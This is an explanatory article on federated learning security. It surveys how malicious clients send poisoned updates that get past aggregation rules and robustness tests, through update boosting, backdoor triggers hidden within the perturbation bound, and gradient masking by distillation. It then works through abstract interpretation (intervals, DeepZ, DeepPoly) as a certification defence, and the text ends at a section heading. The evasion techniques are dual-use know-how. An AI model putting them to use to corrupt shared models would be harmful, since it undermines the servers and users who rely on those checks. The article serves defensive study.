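# Abstract interpretation for detecting stealthy poisoned model updates in federated learning

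## Why can a server accept a poisoned update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many participants' data without pooling it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on the method, lists uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank. Privacy law has helped federated learning spread, because a hospital or bank can take part without handing over its records.

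Federated learning also keeps the server from seeing how a client arrived at its weights. In a stealthy poisoned update, a malicious client sends weights that pass the server's ordinary tests but leave a weakness in the model for the attacker to use later. One way to catch such an update is abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that computes bounds on everything a neural network can output for a whole set of inputs, where an ordinary test tries only some of them. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the server compute these bounds every round and refuse a model that fails the check. The literature directly on this idea is small and centres on that workshop paper. The bounds take a lot of computation, so the case for using them depends on where less demanding defences stop working.

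### One round of training

In each round of training, the server sends the current weights to a small set of clients, called the quorum, which is usually chosen at random. Each client runs some passes of gradient descent on its own data and sends back an update, which is either its new weights or the change from the old ones. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model, and chooses a new quorum.

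The standard way to combine updates is a weighted average, known as FedAvg:

new model = old model + Σ wᵢ · Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change that client i sends, and wᵢ is that client's share of the quorum's data. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All fourteen support FedAvg, and eleven list no defence against malicious updates.

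A client can counteract averaging by scaling up its update. If ten clients have equal weight, the server divides each update by ten, so a client that first multiplies its update by ten cancels the division. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, with one malicious client among ten and a dataset of clothing images. They wanted the shared model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds it did so with high confidence, and it still reached good accuracy on everything else.

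That experiment also shows how a poisoned update differs from poisoned data. A client that poisons its data mislabels some examples and then trains as instructed, so training still determines its update, whereas a client that poisons the update can send any numbers it likes. In the experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, the boosted update worked but mislabelled data alone did not, even when the client added about as many false examples as it had real ones.

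They also described two checks a server can run: whether an update lowers accuracy on held-out data, and whether its distance from the other updates is unusually large or small. The crude boosted update failed both. When they added both checks to the malicious client's training objective, the new update avoided detection in most rounds. Another version alternated between the attacker's goal and the ordinary training loss, and it avoided detection in almost every round.

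### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor is a planted behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern, called the trigger. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that normally recognises aeroplanes but labels them "horse" when a small mark appears in the corner of the picture. Because the model behaves well without the trigger, ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

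A classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to push a wrong class's logit above the correct class's. Making one requires no tampering with training. The perturbation bound limits how much any single input value may change. For colour photographs, a common bound is 8/255, which means each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

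The standard way to find such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a real image, the attacker computes how the model's error would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, and moves any pixel that is past the bound back to it. The attacker repeats these steps, often dozens of times. PGD is a search, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

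Adversarial training builds the search into learning. For each training image x with label y, the client looks for the worst permitted change δ and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the changed image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where ε is the perturbation bound. Zizzo and colleagues study a server that wants a robust model and so tells all its clients to train this way. Their attacker wants the finished model to score well under PGD and to remain easy to fool for someone who knows where to push.

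### Rules that limit outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. The simplest such rule is the coordinate-wise median. For each weight separately, the server sorts the clients' values and keeps the middle one. A client gains nothing by sending an enormous number, because only the number's place in the order matters.

Krum compares whole updates. Suppose n clients take part and the server assumes that at most k are malicious. The server scores each update by adding up the squared distances from that update to its n − k − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead. Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates, then, for each weight, averages the values in that set that are closest to the median.

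Each aggregation rule tolerates only a limited number of malicious clients. If k of n clients are malicious, the median requires an honest majority, so k can be at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 1. Krum requires n > 2k + 2, and Bulyan requires n ≥ 4k + 3. With five clients in the quorum, the median therefore tolerates two malicious clients, Krum one, and Bulyan none.

The median fails completely beyond the limit. Suppose two honest clients propose 0.10 and 0.12 for some weight and three malicious clients all propose 0.40. The median is 0.40, and it stays there whatever the honest clients propose, because three of the five values are 0.40. The same holds for every weight in the network, so the server adopts the malicious model exactly. A plain average would have given 0.284, which at least reflects the honest clients a little. Krum does no better than the median here. With k set to one, it scores each update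 by its distance to its two nearest neighbours, so the three identical updates score zero, the lowest possible score, and Krum selects one of them.

### How often does the attacker hold a majority?

An attacker needs a majority in only one quorum, the group of clients the server draws for a round, rather than among all clients. Zizzo and colleagues' experiments use 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and the server draws five each round. The malicious clients cannot choose when they take part. They attack only when training is nearly finished and at least three of them are in the same quorum.

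If m of the 500 clients are malicious, the probability that exactly j of the five are malicious is C(m, j) · C(500 − m, 5 − j) / C(500, 5), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing over j = 3, 4 and 5 gives the chance of a malicious majority. The table also shows the chance of exceeding the limits of Krum and Bulyan, which are lower than a majority.

| Malicious clients among 500 | Median's limit exceeded (3 or more of 5) | Krum's limit exceeded (2 or more) | Bulyan's limit exceeded (1 or more) |
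|---|---|---|---|
| 175 (35%) | 23.4% of rounds | 57.2% | 88.5% |
| 50 (10%) | 0.82% | 8.1% | 41.1% |
| 5 (1%) | 0.00048% | 0.079% | 4.9% |

With 175 malicious clients, the attacker waits a little over four rounds on average for a majority, and the chance of at least one within ten rounds is about 93%. A run of 2,000 rounds would contain about 470 such rounds, so the median would not protect the model, however well it worked in the others. With five malicious clients, a majority occurs in about five rounds per million. A run of 2,000 rounds then has roughly a 1% chance of containing one, a risk that a server could ignore for most purposes.

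The risk depends heavily on the share of clients that are malicious. Chen and colleagues argue that 1% to 10% is realistic, against the 20% to 50% that earlier attack papers often needed, because breaking into devices at scale is expensive. If a server draws ten clients out of 100, an attacker who wants at least four of them in nearly every round must control about 70 of the 100. Their estimate rests on what attackers can afford, not on a count of compromised clients in working systems. By that estimate, the 35% used in the 2021 experiments is too high. But their objection applies mainly to attacks that need malicious clients in round after round, and an attacker who can wait needs only one favorable round. At 10%, the top of the realistic range, the table gives about 16 malicious majorities in 2,000 rounds.

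A larger quorum makes a malicious majority less likely. If the server drew 50 clients a round instead of five, even a 35% malicious share would produce a majority in fewer than 1% of rounds. The attacker benefits, however, when honest devices are available only part of the time. Phones often take part only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, as Zizzo and colleagues note, but a malicious device can pretend to meet all three conditions at any hour. If the honest devices are available a tenth of the time and five malicious ones are always available, the server is in effect drawing from about 50 honest clients and five malicious ones. The malicious devices then make up a much larger share of the available clients than of the registered ones, and the chance of a malicious majority rises from five in a million to about 0.4% per round.

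### Harm without a majority

All this assumes that a robust rule works as long as its limit holds. Recent experiments give reason to doubt even that.

Syros and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50 clients. Ten were malicious, and the server drew 25 clients each round, so the malicious ones could never form a majority. The poisoned data amounted to 1.25% of the number of clean samples. When the server combined updates using the median, the model classified 87.5% of clean test images correctly, slightly more than the 87.1% it reached without an attack, and the backdoor worked 95.3% of the time. With plain averaging the backdoor worked 85.5% of the time, so the median gave no protection here. The experimenters had chosen training settings in which the undefended attack succeeds, and on a set of handwritten characters,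 with twice the poisoning rate, Multi-Krum limited the backdoor's success rate to 5%. Their own defence cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.3%, but it lowered accuracy by more than eleven points and largely failed on that dataset when clients held different mixtures of classes.

A robust rule keeps the combined update close to the honest ones, but it does not guarantee that two nearby sets of weights behave alike on every input. A backdoor may need only a small, consistent shift in the weights.

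*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a better-informed attacker, which knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. One malicious client out of 20 was enough to get a backdoor past Krum, with a success rate of 97.3%. Chen and colleagues consider such access to honest updates impractical, so this result is better read as a worst case. Fenaux and colleagues also combined outlier filters with fine-tuning on a small clean dataset, and the three best combinations kept the success rate between 14% and 36% against eight malicious clients out of 20.

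Updates inside the accepted region can also do cruder damage. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues reported an attack that raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 to 83.6% under the median, 45.6% under Multi-Krum and 90% under Bulyan. An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing among ten classes. They simulated 1,000 clients over 2,000 rounds, drawing a tenth of the clients each round, and state only that the malicious share was below half.

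Neither the median nor Krum nor Bulyan defends well against both targeted attacks, which aim to cause chosen errors, and attacks meant to ruin accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings, with every client taking part in every round. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, targeted attacks (mostly backdoors) succeeded on average 76.7% of the time under plain averaging, 42.4% under the median, 29.1% under Krum and 27.8% under Bulyan. Under attacks meant to ruin accuracy, the model averaged 72.5% accuracy with the median, but 58.4% with Krum and 56.4% with Bulyan, both worse than the 62.4% with plain averaging. FLTrust performed best overall on MNIST. It has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and weigh each client's update by its agreement with the result. With FLTrust, targeted attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time, and accuracy was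 92.0% under the other attacks.

Attack papers may still overstate the danger. When Chen and colleagues re-ran six backdoor attacks with random participation, unequal devices and at most 10% malicious clients, the results became erratic. On one tabular dataset, a single attack stayed effective while three others did poorly. On another, at one share of malicious clients, the backdoor worked only by severely reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Several attacks on images and text remained strong, however. These tests used plain averaging and no defence.

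A server with held-out data can test the combined model before adopting it. Zizzo and colleagues assume that it does, measuring both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack. These tests would expose an attack that drives the error rate to 90%, but they are much weaker against a backdoor because the server does not know the trigger. The PGD score can also be misleading when the model's gradients are uninformative (gradient masking).

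## How can a model look robust and still be weak?

When the gradient of a model's error is zero, PGD has no direction to move in and finds no adversarial images, so the server records a high robust accuracy (the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack). Zizzo and colleagues consider one attacker who exploits this by flattening the gradients, and another who leaves the gradients alone and plants a backdoor with a trigger faint enough to lie within the perturbation bound.

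### How large logits hide the gradient

The last step of a classifier, called softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and a lower one concentrates it on the most probable class. Changing T never changes which class is most probable.

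Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out how this loss changes with the image x when T is 1:

∇loss = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ  (summing over the wrong classes i)

Each logit's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on the probabilities. Suppose a three-class model outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the coefficients are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. These give PGD a clear direction to follow.

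Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's decision on every image unchanged, but it raises the gap between the top two classes to 200 and lowers the second class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to zero and the correct one to 1. All three coefficients, and therefore the gradient, become exactly zero. Under a per-pixel bound, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it can still work when the gradient is tiny but not when it is exactly zero.

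A weak model can look robust by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary, undefended classifiers that read marks on ballots. The gradient vanished for a mark whose two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, but not for a similar-looking mark whose logits were 18.5 and −18.1. Under a cross-entropy attack, one network's robust accuracy was 16.8% at a bound of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. A larger bound only gives the attacker more options, so robust accuracy that rises with the bound means the attack is failing. Even at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the whole picture, robust accuracy was 64.4%. The same attack with a different loss reduced it to zero at every bound.

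### Distillation as an attack

Defensive distillation produces such large logits through training. Its inventors meant it to protect networks from adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a "teacher" network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Replace each training label with the teacher's probabilities, for instance 80% for the digit 7 and 20% for the digit 1.
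3. Train a second network on these soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

During training, softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

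Distillation cut the success rate of one well-known attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack by dividing the logits by the temperature before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network and 86% against an ordinary one, so distillation added no real protection.

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) used this failed defence to attack federated adversarial training. They simulated 51 clients, all taking part in every round, with a server that used Krum to select a single client's update. Up to 24 clients were malicious, which is a minority and the most that Krum is designed to tolerate. Each malicious client started from the shared weights and ran distillation at a temperature of 100 on its own data. When the client changed all the weights, its update was too far from the honest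 ones and Krum rejected it, so the researchers retrained only the layer with the fewest weights, and Krum accepted the result.

| Model under Krum | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Ordinary accuracy | 97.41% | 85.49% |
| Honest | Robust accuracy, PGD | 81.82% | 70.02% |
| Distilled | Ordinary accuracy | 88.42% | 77.33% |
| Distilled | Robust accuracy, PGD | 81.99% | 67.41% |
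| Distilled | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | 12.64% | 33.74% |
| Distilled | Robust accuracy, logit-scaled attack | 0.29% | 4.19% |

Under PGD, the distilled MNIST model looked as robust as the honest one, but an attacker who knew about the distillation could fool it on nearly every image. A transfer attack doesn't need the target's gradients because it makes adversarial examples on a different model and then tries them on the target. The logit-scaled attack restores the gradients by dividing the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did.

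Ordinary accuracy also fell by eight or nine points, which the server might have detected. The attack was harder to detect in the 2021 experiments of Zizzo and colleagues, where the attacker waited for a majority in the quorum. On MNIST, the distilled model had a lower ordinary accuracy than the honest one (97.23% against 98.78%) but a higher PGD score (95.22% against 92.03%). On CIFAR-10, the distilled model beat the honest one on both measures, so a server choosing between them on these scores would pick the corrupted model.

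In the 2020 study, the distillation attack failed against Bulyan and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean handles each weight separately, averaging the values closest to the median. With 51 clients and a setting that tolerates 24 malicious ones, it averages only three values per weight, and those three can come from different clients for different weights. This prevents the precise control over many weights at once that the attack needs.

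Zizzo and colleagues had more success against the trimmed mean and Bulyan with a cruder attack, in which malicious clients send values 1 or 1.5 standard deviations below the average for each weight. On MNIST, this reduced robust accuracy from 92.82% to 46.20% under the trimmed mean and from 92.71% to 79.01% under Bulyan. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from about 70% under both rules to 50.54% under the trimmed mean and 60.09% under Bulyan. An ordinary PGD test reveals this damage, so the attack is not stealthy. The median also fails to keep out a distilled model once malicious clients hold a majority in the quorum.

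### A trigger inside the bound

The 2021 attacker uses faint vertical stripes as the backdoor trigger. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the stripes change a pixel by 0.1, while the clients train against changes of up to 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the stripes change a pixel by 6/255, and the training covers changes of up to 8/255. The attacker trains the model adversarially, as instructed, but also trains it to assign striped images to a chosen class.

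Keeping the trigger faint makes this a fair test of adversarial training, because training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection against large changes to a few. An attacker who could add a bright patch could make even an unpoisoned model misclassify images, and would not need a backdoor.

A striped image that the model misclassifies is an adversarial example within the bound, so PGD could find it. But PGD follows the slope of the loss around the original image, which need not lead towards the stripes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the trigger requires many of them to change in a particular pattern. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 models and found many errors, but they were not mainly in the planted class. When aimed at that class, PGD often reached it, though possibly through changes unrelated to the backdoor.

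On MNIST, Zizzo and colleagues' backdoored model scored 94.10% under PGD, again above the honest model. On CIFAR-10 it scored 32.47%, against 40.24% for the honest model, a gap that a PGD test alone might expose. They do not report how often the stripes made the model predict the chosen class, so the strength of the backdoor is unclear.

Adversarial training sometimes removes a trigger this small when the training is honest. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) poisoned MNIST data and then trained adversarially, and the backdoor worked at most 5% of the time. With 5% of the data poisoned, an ordinary model misclassified only 1% of the training set, so it had learned most of the false labels. The adversarially trained model misclassified 7%, which suggests that it had not. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the effect on CIFAR-10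 depended on the perturbation bound, with backdoor success starting to fall only beyond 16/255, twice the usual bound. In both studies the attacker controlled only the data, whereas a malicious client can keep training until the model both responds to the trigger and scores well under PGD.

### Would better tests be enough?

The 0.29% in the table came from an attack, not a proof. The objection is right about distillation, because a server could run the same attack, or try adversarial examples made on an earlier version of the model, and reject the distilled update without computing any bounds.

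The server would not even have to guess the temperature. Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the earlier example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give −2/4, or −0.5. Logits of 500, 300 and 100 give −200/400, which is also −0.5, so multiplying the logits no longer hides a model's weakness.

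DLR is part of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other DLR. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. One published defence had 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under DLR. Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models and found 48 less robust than their makers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. For an image that withstands all four attacks, the suite takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 additional queries, compared with 40 steps for the PGD test on MNIST in the 2020 federated study.

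AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Newer software checks for gradient masking before it runs the attacks that take more compute. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports that such a check was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. Talluri also notes that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings, so a server may find masking when there is no attacker.

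A model can also score well against AutoAttack and still be weak. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that adds random noise to its input and combines predictions from several layers. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. The researchers replaced the combining step with a simple average, attacked that simpler model over many random draws, and tried the resulting images on the original. Robust accuracy fell to about 11%.

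An existing diagnostic would have given a warning. The tester retrains the last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds them. The attack in the defence's original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time. A federated server could run this check too, and unlike Zhang and colleagues, it chooses the network's architecture, so a client cannot add noise or a new combining step. But a client can still choose the weights, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks with no component known to destroy gradients.

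The case for relying on tests is weaker for the striped backdoor. Rescaling the logits helps only if large logits are hiding the gradient, and the backdoor doesn't depend on that. Zizzo and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their backdoored models, so whether it would find the stripes is unknown.

Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that if a robust training method admits an undetectable backdoor, a malicious trainer can produce a model that has an adversarial example for every input, yet that no efficient test can tell from a robust one. Their constructions that stay hidden even from someone who inspects the weights cover only simple kinds of network and rely on cryptographic assumptions. The result also limits proofs of robustness, because an efficient method that certified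 the honest model and rejected the backdoored one would itself be a test that distinguishes them.

A proof covers every image within a bound, without searching for adversarial examples. Given an MNIST image and a bound of 0.1, the server computes limits on the logits for all images within that bound, including the striped version. If these limits show that the correct class always has the highest logit, no attack within the bound can change the prediction, including attacks not yet invented. The server doesn't need to know the temperature or the trigger. In the 2021 experiments, the proof failed at that bound on every tested image for both corrupted MNIST models.

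The guarantee applies only to the images the server checks and the bound it chooses. A proof at 0.1 would not cover stripes of magnitude 0.15. A successful attack gives clearer evidence than a failed proof, because it produces an image that the model gets wrong. The server need only confirm that the image is within the bound. This check is worthwhile because a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack allowed changes ten times too large. A failed proof may mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the computed limits were too loose to rule one out.

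## How does abstract interpretation prove that a prediction cannot change?

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in the late 1970s to prove properties of computer programs. A program may have too many possible runs to test, so abstract interpretation works with a larger set that includes them all and is simple enough to compute. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains that if this larger set contains no errors, the program has none either.

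Suppose an analysis records only whether each variable is positive, negative or zero. A positive number times a negative number is always negative, so the analysis gets the sign of the product right. A positive number plus a negative number could have any sign, so the analysis has to allow all three possibilities. If the program then divides by that sum, the analysis warns of a possible division by zero, even if the program only ever adds 5 and −3. Cousot calls this a false alarm. Such an analysis can raise false alarms, but it can't miss a real error.

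An abstract domain consists of the type of description an analysis uses, such as signs, and rules for how each operation changes that description. These rules are called abstract transformers. For neural networks, the descriptions are usually geometric shapes that enclose a set of numbers.

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, brought the method to neural networks. To check one image at one perturbation bound, a server takes three steps:

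1. It describes an enclosure that contains every image within the bound.
2. It passes the enclosure through the network one layer at a time, computing at each layer a new enclosure that contains everything the layer could output.
3. At the end, it subtracts each wrong class's logit from the correct class's logit and computes the lowest value each difference could take.

If all the differences stay above zero, no permitted change to the image can alter the prediction. A ten-class model requires nine such differences. Checking every image individually is infeasible, since allowing just two values for each pixel of an MNIST image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits.

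### Soundness and completeness

The argument depends on the enclosure never leaving anything out. Let F be one layer, and let F# be the abstract transformer that turns an enclosure A of the layer's inputs into an enclosure of its outputs. The transformer is sound if

F(x) lies in F#(A), for every x in A

If every layer's transformer is sound, the guarantee holds for the whole network. The enclosure after layer one contains everything layer one can output, so the enclosure after layer two contains everything layer two can output, and so on to the logits.

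A verifier, the program that carries out the whole check, can also be sound or complete. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) allow a verifier to return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it returns "true" only when the property holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "false" only when the property fails, so a complete verifier confirms every property that holds.

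An unsound verifier may lead a federated server to accept a weak model as proved, while a sound but incomplete one may lead it to refuse a good model. The methods below are all sound and incomplete, at least in exact arithmetic. Rounding may break soundness, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that zonotope proofs are not sound in general for networks on real hardware.

Cousot notes in *Abstract Interpretation* (2008) that no automatic tool can always finish, never be wrong and confirm every true property of every ordinary program. Neural networks are easier in principle, because robustness is decidable for feedforward networks built from ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (2025). But the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves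 every case in time that grows only moderately with network size. Incomplete verifiers run faster but fail to confirm some true properties.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a model with two inputs, a and b, each currently 0.25, and a perturbation bound of 0.25. Each input can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. The model computes

p = 2a + b  and  q = a − b

and then applies a ReLU to each and adds 0.3 to the first:

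z₁ = max(0, p) + 0.3  and  z₂ = max(0, q)

Zizzo and colleagues illustrate their method with the same layer, without the added 0.3. z₁ and z₂ are the logits of two classes, and the model predicts class 1 whenever z₁ is larger. The server has to determine whether z₁ is always larger.

The model is small enough that algebra gives the exact answer. When a is at least b, the margin z₁ − z₂ equals 0.3 + a + 2b. When a is less than b, z₂ is zero and the margin equals 0.3 + 2a + b. Both expressions are smallest when a and b are zero, where they equal 0.3. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.3, so the prediction cannot change.

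### Intervals lose the connection between outputs

The simplest enclosure is an interval, which gives each number a lowest and a highest value. In the example, p lies between 0 and 1.5, and q between −0.5 and 0.5. After the ReLUs and the added 0.3, z₁ lies between 0.3 and 1.8, and z₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Because this is negative, the server cannot use these intervals to prove that the prediction stays the same.

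All four ranges are exact, but interval analysis bounds each logit separately and ignores that both depend on the same input. The calculation therefore combines the lowest z₁ with the highest z₂, which no input can produce together. z₁ is 0.3 only when both inputs are zero, while z₂ is 0.5 only when a is 0.5 and b is zero, and at that point z₁ is 1.3.

### Zonotopes keep the connection

A zonotope writes each number as a centre plus a sum of error terms:

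x = α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

Each αᵢ is a fixed coefficient, and each eᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1. Several numbers can share the same error terms, which record how those numbers vary together. Zizzo and colleagues describe the error terms as taking only the values −1 and 1. Those two values are enough to find a sum's maximum and minimum, but the enclosure must also include everything in between.

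The two inputs in the example become

a = 0.25 + 0.25e₁  and  b = 0.25 + 0.25e₂

Multiplying and adding work term by term:

p = 0.75 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
q = 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂

To recover a range, the server sums the absolute values of the coefficients, then adds the sum to the centre and subtracts it from the centre. For p this gives 0.75 ± 0.75, the same 0 to 1.5 as before. But this form also limits which values of p and q can occur together. When plotted, the possible pairs form a parallelogram with an area of 0.75. The rectangle that intervals allow has an area of 1.5, so half of it consists of pairs the model can never produce.

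The analysis is exact so far because zonotopes lose no precision in affine steps, which only multiply by fixed weights, add, and shift by a constant. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine, and all the imprecision comes from the ReLUs.

### The DeepZ rule for a ReLU

The zonotope transformer in AI2 was general-purpose, slow and imprecise. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with one designed for the functions that networks use. This system is DeepZ, and Zizzo and colleagues use its ReLU rule for federated learning.

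Suppose a ReLU's input x has the range [l, u]. If l is positive, the ReLU leaves the zonotope unchanged. If u is zero or less, the output is zero. If the range crosses zero, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that it passes x on for some permitted inputs and outputs zero for others. Its graph then bends inside the range, so no zonotope can represent it exactly.

DeepZ encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sloping ones. Any slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid enclosure if the sloping sides are far enough apart, so DeepZ picks the slope with the smallest area. The lower side is always the line λx, which touches the graph at zero. The position of the upper side depends on the slope:

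- With a shallow slope, the upper side must clear the graph's right end, where both x and the output equal u. The area is (1 − λ) · u · (u − l), which shrinks as λ grows.
- With a steep slope, it must clear the left end, where x is l and the output is zero. The area is λ · (−l) · (u − l), which grows with λ.

The two areas are equal at λ = u/(u − l), where the upper side touches both ends, and that is the minimum. The output is then the line halfway between the sloping sides, plus a new error term that covers the distance to either side:

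output = λx + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

In the example, p never goes below zero, so its ReLU changes nothing. But q ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so λ = 0.5/1 = 0.5 and μ = 0.25/2 = 0.125. This gives

z₂ = 0.5(0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂) + 0.125 + 0.125e₃
  = 0.125 + 0.125e₁ − 0.125e₂ + 0.125e₃

Adding 0.3 to p gives z₁ = 1.05 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂. The server now subtracts:

z₁ − z₂ = 0.925 + 0.375e₁ + 0.375e₂ − 0.125e₃

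The coefficients add up to 0.875, so the margin cannot fall below 0.925 − 0.875 = 0.05. This is above zero, so the server has proved that the model predicts class 1 for all of the infinitely many permitted pairs of inputs.

The proof works because the server subtracts z₂ from z₁ before turning the result into a range, which lets their shared error terms partly cancel. If it had turned z₁ and z₂ into ranges first, it would have had 0.3 to 1.8 for z₁ and −0.25 to 0.5 for z₂, and the lowest margin would again have been −0.2.

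The proved margin is still 0.25 below the true margin, entirely because of the new error term. When both inputs are zero, e₁ and e₂ are both −1, and the zonotope allows any z₂ from 0 to 0.25, although the real ReLU outputs exactly zero.

A larger network can contain thousands of unstable ReLUs. Each adds its own error term, and later layers multiply and combine these errors. A larger perturbation bound makes the problem worse because more ReLUs become unstable and the ranges of those already unstable get wider.

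### DeepPoly

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which gives each neuron one straight line as a lower bound and another as an upper bound. Unlike in DeepZ, the two lines need not be parallel. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the same as in DeepZ, and the lower line is either zero or x, whichever encloses the smaller area.

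The resulting triangle is never larger than DeepZ's parallelogram. The two areas are equal when the range is symmetric around zero, as in the example. For a ReLU with a range from −0.1 to 0.5, the parallelogram has an area of 0.05 and the triangle 0.03.

To bound a margin, DeepPoly replaces each neuron with its line in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. In the example, the upper line for z₂ is 0.5q + 0.25, so

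z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.3 + 2a + b − 0.5(a − b) − 0.25 = 0.05 + 1.5a + 1.5b

Since a and b are at least zero, the minimum is 0.05, the same as with DeepZ.

| Method | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Intervals | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 0.3 to 1.8 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.05 |
| DeepPoly | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 |

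DeepZ allows z₂ to be negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its range for z₂ is looser than the one plain intervals give. This does no harm here because only the highest value of z₂ matters for whether the prediction can change. It can matter in a deeper network, where later layers may add some ReLU outputs and subtract others.

DeepPoly's bounds could be tighter still if it kept both lower lines, zero and x. But a sum of n such neurons would then have 2ⁿ possible lower bounds. General polyhedra, which allow any number of linear constraints, have the same exponential growth.

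### Precision and cost on real networks

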